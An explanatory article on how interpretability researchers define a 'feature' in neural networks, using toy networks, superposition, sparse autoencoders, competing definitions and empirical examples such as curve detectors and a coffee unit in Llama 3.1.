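# What counts as a feature in a neural network, and why researchers study synthetic features

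## Networks, weights and the two meanings of "feature"

In research on neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a photograph or the language of a sentence. Features are the basic unit of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers identify the properties that a network detects, then trace how later parts of the network combine them. They do not agree on an exact definition of a feature, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". Because nobody has a complete list of the features that a real network has learned, many researchers also experiment with synthetic features, which are input variables that they generate themselves and whose values they therefore know.

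### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. For example, a network's input could be the brightness of the left and right pixels in a two-pixel picture, each given as a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network's task is to output how much brighter the left pixel is than the right, or 0 if the left pixel is not brighter. If the left pixel is 1.0 and the right pixel is 0.5, the correct output is 0.5.

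A neuron multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the products. Most neurons also add a constant, called the bias, but the one in this example has none. If the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5 and both weights start at 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The neuron then passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common one is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so 0.75 stays 0.75. Researchers call the result the neuron's activation, and they say that the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example with a different activation function, the sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The neuron in that example has a sum of −2.0 and outputs about 0.12, where ReLU would have given 0.

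The network output 0.75, and the correct answer was 0.5. A loss turns such errors into a single number, here the squared difference, 0.25² = 0.0625. Training means changing the weights so that the loss falls. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, which is twice the error times the input that the weight multiplies. That is 2 × 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.5 for the left weight and 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the right one. Training then moves each weight in the opposite direction by a small step, here 0.2 times its rate. The left weight drops to 0.4 and the right weight to 0.45, so the network now outputs 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.625 for the same picture. This halves the error and reduces the loss to a quarter of its previous value.

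One picture is not enough to determine the weights. This one lowered the left weight, which has to end up higher than it started. Updates from other pictures raise it, and the only weights that bring the loss to zero on every picture are 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. With those weights, the neuron subtracts the right pixel's value from the left's, and ReLU replaces any negative result with 0. For example, 0.3 on the left and 0.9 on the right give −0.6, which becomes 0.

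Larger networks have many neurons arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. If the example had a second neuron with weights −1 and 1, that neuron would fire when the right pixel is brighter. The layer's activations would then form a list of two numbers: (0.5, 0) for the first picture and (0, 0.6) for the last. Each list is a point in a plane called the layer's activation space. A layer with a thousand neurons has an activation space of a thousand dimensions.

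In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses an analogy to explain why researchers look for features. He compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the variables in its memory. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a researcher cannot interpret a weight of −1 without knowing what the numbers at its two ends stand for. The two-pixel network is readable because its inputs came with labels, but the activations deep inside an image classifier have none, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

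### A column of data or a learned property

In most of machine learning, "feature" has an older and plainer meaning. Google's introductory course defines a feature as an input variable, the x in an equation. Someone building a spam filter might record the length of each message and the number of links in it. Each of these measurements is a feature, stored as a column in a table. In the two-pixel network, the features in this sense are the brightness of the left pixel and that of the right pixel. A person chose them, and training does not change them.

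Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean something that a network came to represent through training. In this sense, the first neuron's feature is "brighter on the left than on the right", which is a small piece of edge. The data has no column for it. This is an easy case, because the correct outputs already contained the answer. But InceptionV1, a real image classifier often used in this research, learned from pictures labelled by category, and it still has a family of neurons that respond to curves.

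A synthetic feature combines parts of both meanings. The experimenter picks the columns, as in the older usage, but the columns represent properties that a network might have learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each number in its artificial inputs as representing one neuron in an imagined, much larger network, where every feature has its own neuron.

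### The property and the thing that carries it

Even within interpretability, the word "feature" has two meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *content* of a representation is the condition outside the system that the system represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. The *vehicle* is the part inside the system that represents it, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

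The sentence "The feature existed before training began" is true of the two-pixel network in the content sense, because some pictures already had bright left sides. It is false in the vehicle sense, because nothing in the network carried the edge until training changed the weights. With its starting weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the neuron only added up brightness, so it gave the same 0.75 for the picture and its mirror image.

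Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, uses quotations to show that the field's best-known papers mix the two meanings. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but they also write of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the content sense, but they too call curve detectors, which are vehicles, a feature.

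The distinction matters because the two senses raise different research questions. Researchers studying content might ask whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only regularities in how words follow one another. Those studying vehicles might ask whether single neurons or combinations of neurons carry the representation. A researcher can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content, or the reverse. For example, someone who finds a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs has found a vehicle, but its content may turn out to be fluffy things in general.

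Recent papers still disagree about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things that researchers call features. These are all internal parts on which an experimenter can intervene, so "feature" here means the part of the network that carries a property, not the property itself. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" only for the pattern in the input. It has separate terms for the direction that encodes the pattern (the feature vector) and for how strongly the pattern is present in a given input (the feature activation). *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, and the feature's representation as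 whatever part of the network's activity one can predict from that result. Using "feature" for the property and "neuron" or "feature direction" for the part that carries it is easy and prevents most of the confusion.

### The observations behind the word

Researchers did not start from a definition. They had found several things in trained networks and wanted one name for them.

Curve detectors are the best-studied case. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers its own orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examines one of them, 3b:379, in detail. It fires in only 11% of cases across the image dataset, and when it fires strongly, the picture reliably contains a curve in its preferred orientation. This neuron therefore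 seems to match a single property.

Work on word vectors suggests that a network can represent a property without giving it its own neuron. Language models store each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. In a famous result, Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got "queen". Elhage and colleagues cite this result as part of their motivation but note that it has been disputed. If it holds, a property like gender corresponds to a direction in the space of word vectors, and no single number in the list has to represent it.

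The third observation was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a subtle property, such as a certain kind of shine or symmetry, by generating images that drive the neuron as high as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared property. A neuron like this is called *polysemantic*, while one that responds to a single feature is called *monosemantic*. Polysemantic neurons undermine the plan of reading a network weight by weight. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections. Elhage and colleagues add that in large language models, neurons that match a clean feature seem to be rare.

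Researchers therefore could not simply use the neuron as the unit of explanation. They needed a word for something that sometimes coincides with a neuron but often does not.

### Directions, bases and superposition

Much of this research takes the *linear representation hypothesis* as a working assumption. Elhage and colleagues split it into the claims that a network's activations can be described in terms of features that are understandable independently of each other, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are fixed vectors. Only this step from strengths to activations has to be linear. A feature's strength can still be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input, as the strength of a curve feature is of the pixels. The hypothesis has not been proven, and whether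 a given layer satisfies it depends partly on what one counts as a feature.

A *feature direction* is the vector Wᵢ along which a layer represents feature i. In the two-pixel network, the direction for "brighter on the left" is (1, 0), the axis of the first neuron, and the direction for "brighter on the right" is (0, 1). Directions between the axes can be informative too. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and 1 would add the two activations to give the contrast between the pixels, whichever side is brighter. Neither of the first two neurons gives this contrast by itself.

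A layer has a *privileged basis* when something in the network's design makes the axes of activation space special. ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron's number separately. Word vectors have no such step. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next weights would change the individual numbers in the vectors but not what the network computes, so asking what the third number in a word vector means makes little sense. The question does make sense in a layer with a privileged basis, where the design encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

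In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap, and when one feature is active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This error, called interference, is easier to keep small in high-dimensional spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate interference when features are rarely active, because they are then seldom active at the same time.

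Superposition is easy to confuse with *polysemanticity*, the observation that some neurons respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, but there are others. For example, if a network stores two features along perpendicular directions that run diagonally between the axes of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic. There is no superposition in this case, because two dimensions have room for two perpendicular directions.

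A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first to find its feature directions. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned list that usually contains many more directions than there are neurons. Its loss penalises differences between the sum and the original activations, as well as the use of too many directions at a time. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) sets out the reasoning, which comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a short one when most of the long list is zero. Researchers commonly call the learned directions "features" too, using the word in the vehicle sense before anyone has checked which property of the input, if any, a direction carries. The method also chooses directions by their statistics in the activations, so researchers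 need a separate experiment to find out whether the first network computes anything with them.

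## Definitions of a feature and the cases that test them

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions, but whether those directions are features depends on what one means by the word. At least nine definitions are in use. Nearly all of them count "curve in this orientation" as a feature of InceptionV1, so easy examples cannot decide between them. Four harder cases can:

- A network represents "cat" and "car". Is "cat+car", the sum of the two, also a feature?
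- AlphaFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, may have discovered a chemical structure that no chemist knows. Is that structure a feature?
- A network sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. One can describe what it represents with two features, four or twenty. Which number is right?
- A researcher can tell from the activations of a network with random weights that a certain word is in the input. Does the network have a feature for that word?

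### Any function of the input

The broadest of the three definitions that Elhage and colleagues consider is that a feature is any function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a number to every possible input. Ilyas and colleagues had used the word this way in 2019 in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The definition is precise, and a researcher can apply it without inspecting a network or deciding what people understand. It works well when the researcher picks a function in advance, such as "1 if the picture contains a curve, otherwise 0", and measures how much of a network's activity depends on it.

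Defining a feature as any function of the input is far too broad. "1 if the pixel values add up to an even number, otherwise 0" is a function of every digital photograph, but it would be odd to call it a feature of an image classifier that doesn't use it. Elhage and colleagues object using the example of cats and cars. If c is how strongly a picture shows a cat and r is how strongly it shows a car, then c + r and c − r are also functions of the picture. Together they carry the same information as c and r, because half their sum is c and half their difference is r. Yet cat and car seem to be features, while cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features.

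All four are equally good functions, so the reason must lie in the data or in the networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same features form reliably in different networks. The statistics of the data could explain why. Suppose that cats and cars each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other. Then c and r are each nonzero in 1% of pictures, while c + r and c − r are each nonzero in about 2%, and in practically the same pictures. Describing pictures by c and r takes fewer nonzero numbers than describing them by c + r and c − r, and c and r vary independently.

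Defining a feature as any function of the input would also make the word "polysemantic" useless. Every neuron computes a single function of the input, so every neuron would respond to exactly one feature, including InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars.

### Properties that people understand

Elhage and colleagues also consider defining a feature as a human-understandable concept present in the input. This definition covers all the examples that led researchers to use the word, from curve detectors to the gender direction in word vectors. It also makes claims about features easy to check, because a person can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and see whether they share the claimed property.

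AlphaFold is offered as a counterexample to defining features as concepts that humans understand. If it relied on a chemical structure that chemists did not understand, the structure would not be a feature under this definition. It would become one when a chemist worked it out, even though the network had not changed. An expert on proteins and a layperson would also list different features for the same network. The definition also does not clearly exclude cat+car, since anyone can understand the phrase "cat or car", so it would need to specify that such a combination is not a concept.

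*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats whether a person can understand a feature and whether the network computes with it as separate questions. A network could compute entirely by manipulating features in superposition even if many of those features matched no concept a person would find interpretable.

Recent work has not fully settled whether a feature must be understandable to humans. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and they state that it need not have a natural human description. They first describe features as representations of *human-interpretable* concepts, but their formal definition of a feature mentions only concepts. The unknown chemical structure is therefore a feature under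 the formal definition but not under the earlier description. They also note that most research looks only at concepts people readily understand, so in practice most researchers still follow the narrower description.

### Neurons in a sufficiently large network

When writing their paper, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition that avoids both problems. A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because neurons that detect them appear in many kinds of vision models once the models are sophisticated enough. The chemical structure in AlphaFold would qualify if larger networks of that kind also reliably had a neuron for it, whether or not a chemist understood it. The hope is that a larger network would also have separate neurons for cats and cars. If so, InceptionV1 mixes them in one neuron only because it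 is too small.

Elhage and colleagues compare the logic of the definition to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus. One first names a property, then asks whether there is some network size at which it gets a neuron. That size can differ between features, so no single network need have a separate neuron for every feature. For example, a network with 100 neurons might dedicate 30 of them to its 30 most important features and pack thousands of others into the remaining 70, while a network with 1,000 neurons might dedicate 300. The 200th most important feature gets its own neuron only in the larger network, and both networks still hold most of their features in superposition. The argument assumes that some features matter more to the loss than others. If all mattered equally, nothing would favour any particular feature, and it might never get a neuron.

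Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular". To tell whether a neuron is dedicated to one property, a researcher has to know what counts as one property. A neuron that fires for cats and cars represents one feature if "cat or car" counts as a feature, and two if it doesn't. The researcher therefore needs to know what the features are before using the definition to identify them. A related complaint is that the definition doesn't explain why a network would dedicate a neuron to one property and not another, so it replaces the question of what a feature is with an equally hard question about large networks.

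Elhage and colleagues reply that the definition at least avoids the problems of the other two. They say it is useful for confirming a feature that researchers already see in many networks, such as the curve detector, but does not help with the much more common features that researchers only hypothesise or observe in superposition. They also think it is important not to commit to a definition too early, and cite *Proofs and Refutations*, in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos shows mathematicians revising their definitions as they find counterexamples.

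This reply is adequate for curve detectors. The definition is less circular because it requires networks to dedicate the neuron *reliably*. Researchers can train several networks separately and check whether a neuron with the same pattern of responses appears in each, without first deciding whether the pattern is one property or two. If networks of every size kept producing the same cat-and-car neuron, anyone who held this definition would have to accept cat+car as a feature. For most features of language models, however, researchers have no such neuron to compare, so the definition remains circular.

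*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probing to look for known properties in language models of different sizes. Sparse probing trains simple classifiers that can read only a few neurons. Some features acquired dedicated neurons in larger models, as the definition predicts. Others split into finer features, while many stayed the same or appeared somewhat randomly. Splitting is a problem for the definition. If a medium-sized network has a neuron for a property and a larger one has replaced it with neurons for three special cases, "sufficiently large" does not pick out a single list of features. The study also found neurons that seemed to respond only to one property, such as the text being Python code, but concluded that no available method could prove this. It is therefore hard to test whether a network has dedicated a neuron to a property, even when the neuron seems to respond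 to nothing else.

### Variables of the network's algorithm

Interpretability researchers often define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm that a network implements. This matches Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program, in which features correspond to variables. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly describe features as the relevant variables in a model's computation, which researchers have to posit and discover as physicists do subatomic particles.

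Under this definition, whether cat+car is a feature depends on what the network does with it. If later layers use "cat" and "car" separately, the sum is not a variable of the algorithm. If the network only has to flag pictures that contain either, the sum may be the variable it uses. AlphaFold's chemical structure is a feature if the network computes with it.

The weakness is that there may be no unique algorithm to find. The best candidates for true primitives come from very small networks trained on mathematical tasks, and even these are difficult to identify. One well-studied network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It represents its inputs by sines and cosines, and researchers have proposed three explanations of what its middle layer does with them, each using different primitives to explain the same outputs. After checking every possible input,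 they first concluded that the layer multiplies the sines and cosines together, but they could not say how. They later hypothesized that it approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives xy. A further analysis found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral.

The eggs and cubes show how several descriptions can fit the same numbers. Suppose a network has to tell red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes apart, and a researcher examines it on twenty pictures. One layer stores colour as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube is then the point (1, 1) in activation space, a red egg (1, −1), a blue cube (−1, 1) and a blue egg (−1, −1). An output neuron for "red cube" can add the two numbers, subtract 1 and apply ReLU, which gives 1 for a red cube and 0 for the other three kinds.

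The natural description has two features, redness and cubeness. But one could also say that the layer has four features, one for each kind of object. The red-cube neuron multiplies both numbers by 1, and the red cube's position is (1, 1), so the same arithmetic can also be described as measuring how closely the activations match a red cube. One could even list twenty features, one for each picture, which amounts to a complete table of what the network does on the pictures examined.

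The longer lists can even look better. Suppose the layer also has a third number for furriness, which is 1 for blue eggs and 0 for everything else. The four kinds of object no longer lie in one plane, so one colour direction and one shape direction can't reproduce all four positions exactly. Four object features can, and only one of them is active per picture instead of two. Because a sparse autoencoder's loss penalises both errors and active features, training may result in the list of four. An autoencoder with room for a long enough list may learn features for individual pictures.

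These descriptions range from memorised cases, through groups of similar cases, to the primitives of the computation. The difference matters when predicting what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. If the twenty pictures included no blue cubes, a researcher with the colour and shape features could still predict that a blue cube would land at (−1, 1), while one with a list of objects would have no entry for it. Elhage and colleagues discuss a larger example from neuroscience, with four shapes in four colours. A network could represent the sixteen combinations with one neuron each, or with four neurons for shape and four for colour. They call the second arrangement decomposable, because "red" means the same thing whatever the shape is.

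Descriptions below the level of primitives are still useful. If a network treats all red cubes alike, a researcher can test it on a few of them instead of on every possible picture, much as a software tester divides inputs into classes. A network probably does memorise some things case by case, such as the birth dates of celebrities, so separate entries may be the correct description there. But it is a mistake to present a list of such descriptions as the variables of the algorithm.

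### Properties that an experimenter can manipulate

In practice, researchers usually call something a feature before they know the network's algorithm. They often use "feature" for a salient property of the input that the network represents, provided that manipulating the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. For example, if increasing the activation along a direction found on French text makes a language model write French, that direction represents a feature in this sense.

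Barez and colleagues formalize this idea by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept. Its activation must both predict the presence or expression of the concept and be causally relevant to it. The structure can be a single direction or have more dimensions. In their example, a neuron for blue should fire strongly at the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere. Changing its activation should also shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

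Research on BERT, a language model from Google, shows why prediction alone is not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict whether a word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The probe was right more than 97% of the time. But other researchers found that similar probes could also learn labels that they had assigned to words at random, so part of the accuracy could come from the probe memorising words. When a third group removed the information that the probe relied on, BERT's performance as a language model barely changed. Since BERT did not seem to depend on that information, part of speech would fail the causal half of Barez and colleagues' definition.

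Intervention also has limits. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot refusing a request. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can claim only that refusal is decodable there, because some other property represented in earlier layers could be affecting both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also claim that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Barez and colleagues add the same caveat to their definition, since a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several structures involved.

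None of this excludes cat+car. If a network has separate directions for cats and cars, an experimenter can push the activations along the direction halfway between them, and the network will respond as if the picture contained more of both. Whether that counts as a sensible change is a matter of taste. Under the formal definition, the answer depends on whether "cat or car" is one distinct concept. The eggs and cubes are similarly ambiguous. Moving the activations from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) changes the network's answer from "red cube" to "blue cube", which one can describe as lowering redness or as swapping one object for another.

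AlphaFold's structure should pass the formal definition, because a concept need not have a human description, but it is harder to test. A researcher can show that an activation predicts a concept only by knowing which inputs contain the concept, and can call a change in behaviour sensible only by knowing what to expect.

### Parts of a network and declared variables

Some definitions don't require a feature to mean anything. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the space that contains a layer's activations or a transformed version of them. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Researchers need separate evidence to show that it means anything. Joshi and colleagues say that when other researchers call an internal part of a network a feature, they now most often mean a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder. *When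 the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this meaning, using "feature" as a technical term for a unit in a sparse autoencoder's large layer.

These definitions are exact, so two researchers can check that they are talking about the same vector before they argue about what it represents. But the definitions do not help with the hard cases. The line halfway between cat and car is a subspace like any other. The plane of colour and shape contains infinitely many lines, so the number of features in the eggs-and-cubes layer has no limit. Red cubes and blue eggs even share a line, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on opposite sides of the origin. A sparse autoencoder does give a definite number, but the researcher largely determines it by choosing the length of the learned list.

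Much theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the features exist. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the features are the numbers in the input, so no one has to discover them. Researchers in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causes behind observed data, similarly assume that hidden factors z generated each observation x through some function, x = g(z). They ask when they can recover z up to the order and scale of its entries. Under this kind of definition, cat+car is a feature if the experimenter declares it one, and the eggs and cubes have two features if the experimenter made the pictures by choosing a colour and a shape. This definition doesn't help with AlphaFold, because nobody knows what structure to declare.

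### Present in the activations or learned from data

A property can be present in a layer's activations without the network having learned it. For example, suppose two neurons receive the two-pixel pictures from earlier, and their weights are chosen arbitrarily as 0.9 and 0.2 for one neuron and 0.4 and 0.7 for the other. For a picture with 1.0 on the left and 0.5 on the right, their activations are 1.0 and 0.75. Twice the difference between these activations is 0.5, which is also the difference in brightness between the left and right pixels. This works for every picture, because 2 × (0.9, 0.2) − 2 × (0.4, 0.7) = (1, −1). A probe could therefore recover the contrast between the pixels exactly, even though the network was never trained.

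Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each of several Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and then on randomised versions of those models. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and redrew everything else. They also used the Pythia models as they were before training. As a control, they took the trained model and replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word occurred.

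Heap and colleagues scored the sparse autoencoders with a common automatic procedure. A large language model reads text on which a unit is active and writes an explanation, such as "words for hot drinks". It then reads passages with certain words marked and judges, using only the explanation, whether the unit was active on those words. More accurate judgements give a higher score. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Other standard measures, such as how accurately the sparse autoencoder reproduced the activations, were broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

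This may happen because random weights preserve structure already present in language. If a word always enters the network as the same vector v, a layer with random weights W always turns it into Wv. The output then has a direction for that word, although the layer has learned nothing about it. Similarly, if the input is a sum of many feature directions, multiplying it by W gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths. In the noise control, the word has no consistent input vector, so the output has no consistent direction for it.

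Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add structure that isn't in the data. They passed artificial data through a small random network and measured how well a sparse autoencoder could describe the outputs with few active directions. The autoencoder did nearly as well when the inputs were noise as when they contained sparse features. A sparse description can therefore reflect the network's design as well as the data or training. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

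The features of trained and random networks differed in a way that the standard scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured whether each unit was active on one word or many. In trained models, the units became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, the units stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, and two earlier results support this caution. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones, and Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer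 models from random ones.

A word that someone can decode from the activations of a random language model is a feature under some definitions and not under others. It meets the definitions that require a function of the input, a property people understand, or a unit in a sparse autoencoder. But changing that unit does not alter the model's behaviour sensibly, because a random model does not behave sensibly to begin with. Whether the word is a primitive of the network's algorithm is less clear. Heap and colleagues point out that preserving the structure of the input is itself a simple computation, and a sparse autoencoder might give a correct description of it. Under the large-network definition, the word is a feature if large trained networks would give it a neuron, even if this network does not.

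*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts the looser definitions of a feature in interpretability with deep learning theory's precise test for whether a network has learned features. The test uses the neural tangent kernel, a number K for each pair of inputs that measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. To compute K, one finds how fast the output for each input changes with each weight, multiplies the two rates for each weight, and adds up the products. If K changes during training, the network has learned features.

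In the single-neuron network from earlier, the starting weights were 0.5 and 0.5, and the neuron was active on both the picture (1.0, 0.5) and its mirror image (0.5, 1.0). While a ReLU neuron is active, the rate for each weight is the input it multiplies, so K = 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1. After training, the weights are 1 and −1, and the neuron is inactive on the mirror image. All the rates for the mirror image are now 0, so K drops to 0. The network now treats the two pictures separately, so by this standard it has learned something. But the change in K does not identify what it learned, and a researcher would still have to interpret the weights to find out that it was "brighter on the left than on the right".

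### Nine definitions and four cases

The answers below follow from the definitions as stated above. The last column is about a word that a researcher can decode from a random network.

| A feature is... | Is cat+car a feature? | Is AlphaFold's unknown structure? | How many for the eggs and cubes? | Is the word in the random network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | Yes | Yes | 2, 4 and 20 all qualify | Yes |
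| a human-understandable property | Only if "cat or car" is a concept | Not until someone understands it | 2 or 4 | Yes |
| a property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | Only if large networks keep the two together | If large networks give it a neuron | Depends on the layer and the size | If large trained networks give it a neuron |
| a primitive of the network's algorithm | Only if the network computes with the sum | If the network computes with it | As many as the algorithm uses | At most in a trivial sense |
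| a salient property that one can manipulate sensibly | Unclear | Hard to tell before someone understands it | 2 or 4 | No |
| a predictive and causally relevant structure | Only if "cat or car" is one concept | Yes, but hard to test | 2 or 4 | No, only predictive |
| a subspace | Yes | Yes, if it occupies one | No limit | Yes |
| a unit in a sparse autoencoder | If the autoencoder learns it | If the autoencoder learns it | Depends on the length of the list | Yes |
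| a variable assumed to exist | If the experimenter declares it | No one can declare it | As many as the experimenter declares | If the experimenter declares it |

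## Learned properties people recognise and ones they did not expect

AlphaFold's unknown structure is hypothetical, but researchers have found real properties in trained networks that they had not expected. Some were easy to understand once somebody looked at them, others remain invisible to people, and a few had familiar names that turned out to be wrong. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and later work has extended them and in places qualified them.

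### Properties that lower the loss

Training favours any property of the input that helps the network produce the right output, whether or not people have a word for it, because using that property lowers the loss.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f of the input x. They consider a classifier that chooses between two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its features is positive and −1 if the sum is negative. A feature's *usefulness* is the average of y × f(x) over the data, which is high when the feature usually has the same sign as the label.

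Suppose the labels are cat (1) and dog (−1), with equally many pictures of each. One feature is 1 if the animal has pointed ears and −1 otherwise, and it agrees with the label in 80% of the pictures of each animal. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Another feature is a pattern in the pixels too faint for a person to see. It agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

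In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, each picture contributes −y times the weighted sum. As a feature's weight grows, this loss falls at a rate equal to the feature's usefulness. If both weights start at 0 and training raises each by 0.1 times that rate, the ears get a weight of 0.06 and the faint pattern gets 0.08, because the pattern predicts better.

The properties that predict well are often ones people had already discovered. McGrath and colleagues (2021) found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it reinvented much of what people know about openings. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite this result in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

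### A property people already name

Coffee is a recent example from a language model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt used publicly available sparse autoencoders to examine Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own autoencoder with about 32,000 units. Each unit came with an automatically generated description, and the one for unit 9463 in layer 18 was "mentions of coffee and related terms".

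Ronge and his coauthors first checked when the unit fires. In an English passage about a café, it fired on "coffee", "espresso" and related words, but missed some specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". It also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage, so it does not depend on one spelling. They then wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from one about quantum fluctuations to one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The unit's average and maximum activation both rose with each level.

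Ronge and his coauthors also amplified and suppressed the unit to see how the model's output changed. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the unit amplified, it continued with coffee. For a prompt about something that Swedes have for breakfast and that grows mainly in Brazil, suppressing the unit changed the continuation from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural", followed by a description of some sort of health product. The unit therefore both predicts the presence of coffee and affects what the model writes. The evidence is a handful of examples, because they did not have the resources to test the unit on a large body of text.

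### A property that got its name after its discovery

InceptionV1 has fifteen neurons in one early layer that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and to smooth or blurred areas on the other. A team that included Chris Olah called them high-low frequency detectors because brightness changes quickly across fine detail, which is a high spatial frequency, and slowly across smooth areas, which is a low one. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the team writes that it would not have expected such a feature.

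When the team generated images to make these neurons fire as strongly as possible, every image had fine detail on one side only. The photographs that activated the neurons often showed something in focus, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird, against a blurred background. But the neurons also fired on the text of a watermark and where the brushed metal of an MP3 player met its shiny screen, so they do not simply detect boundaries between objects.

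For a more controlled test, the team generated patterns with a known frequency on each side of a boundary, and varied the boundary's orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle, as the curve detectors do.

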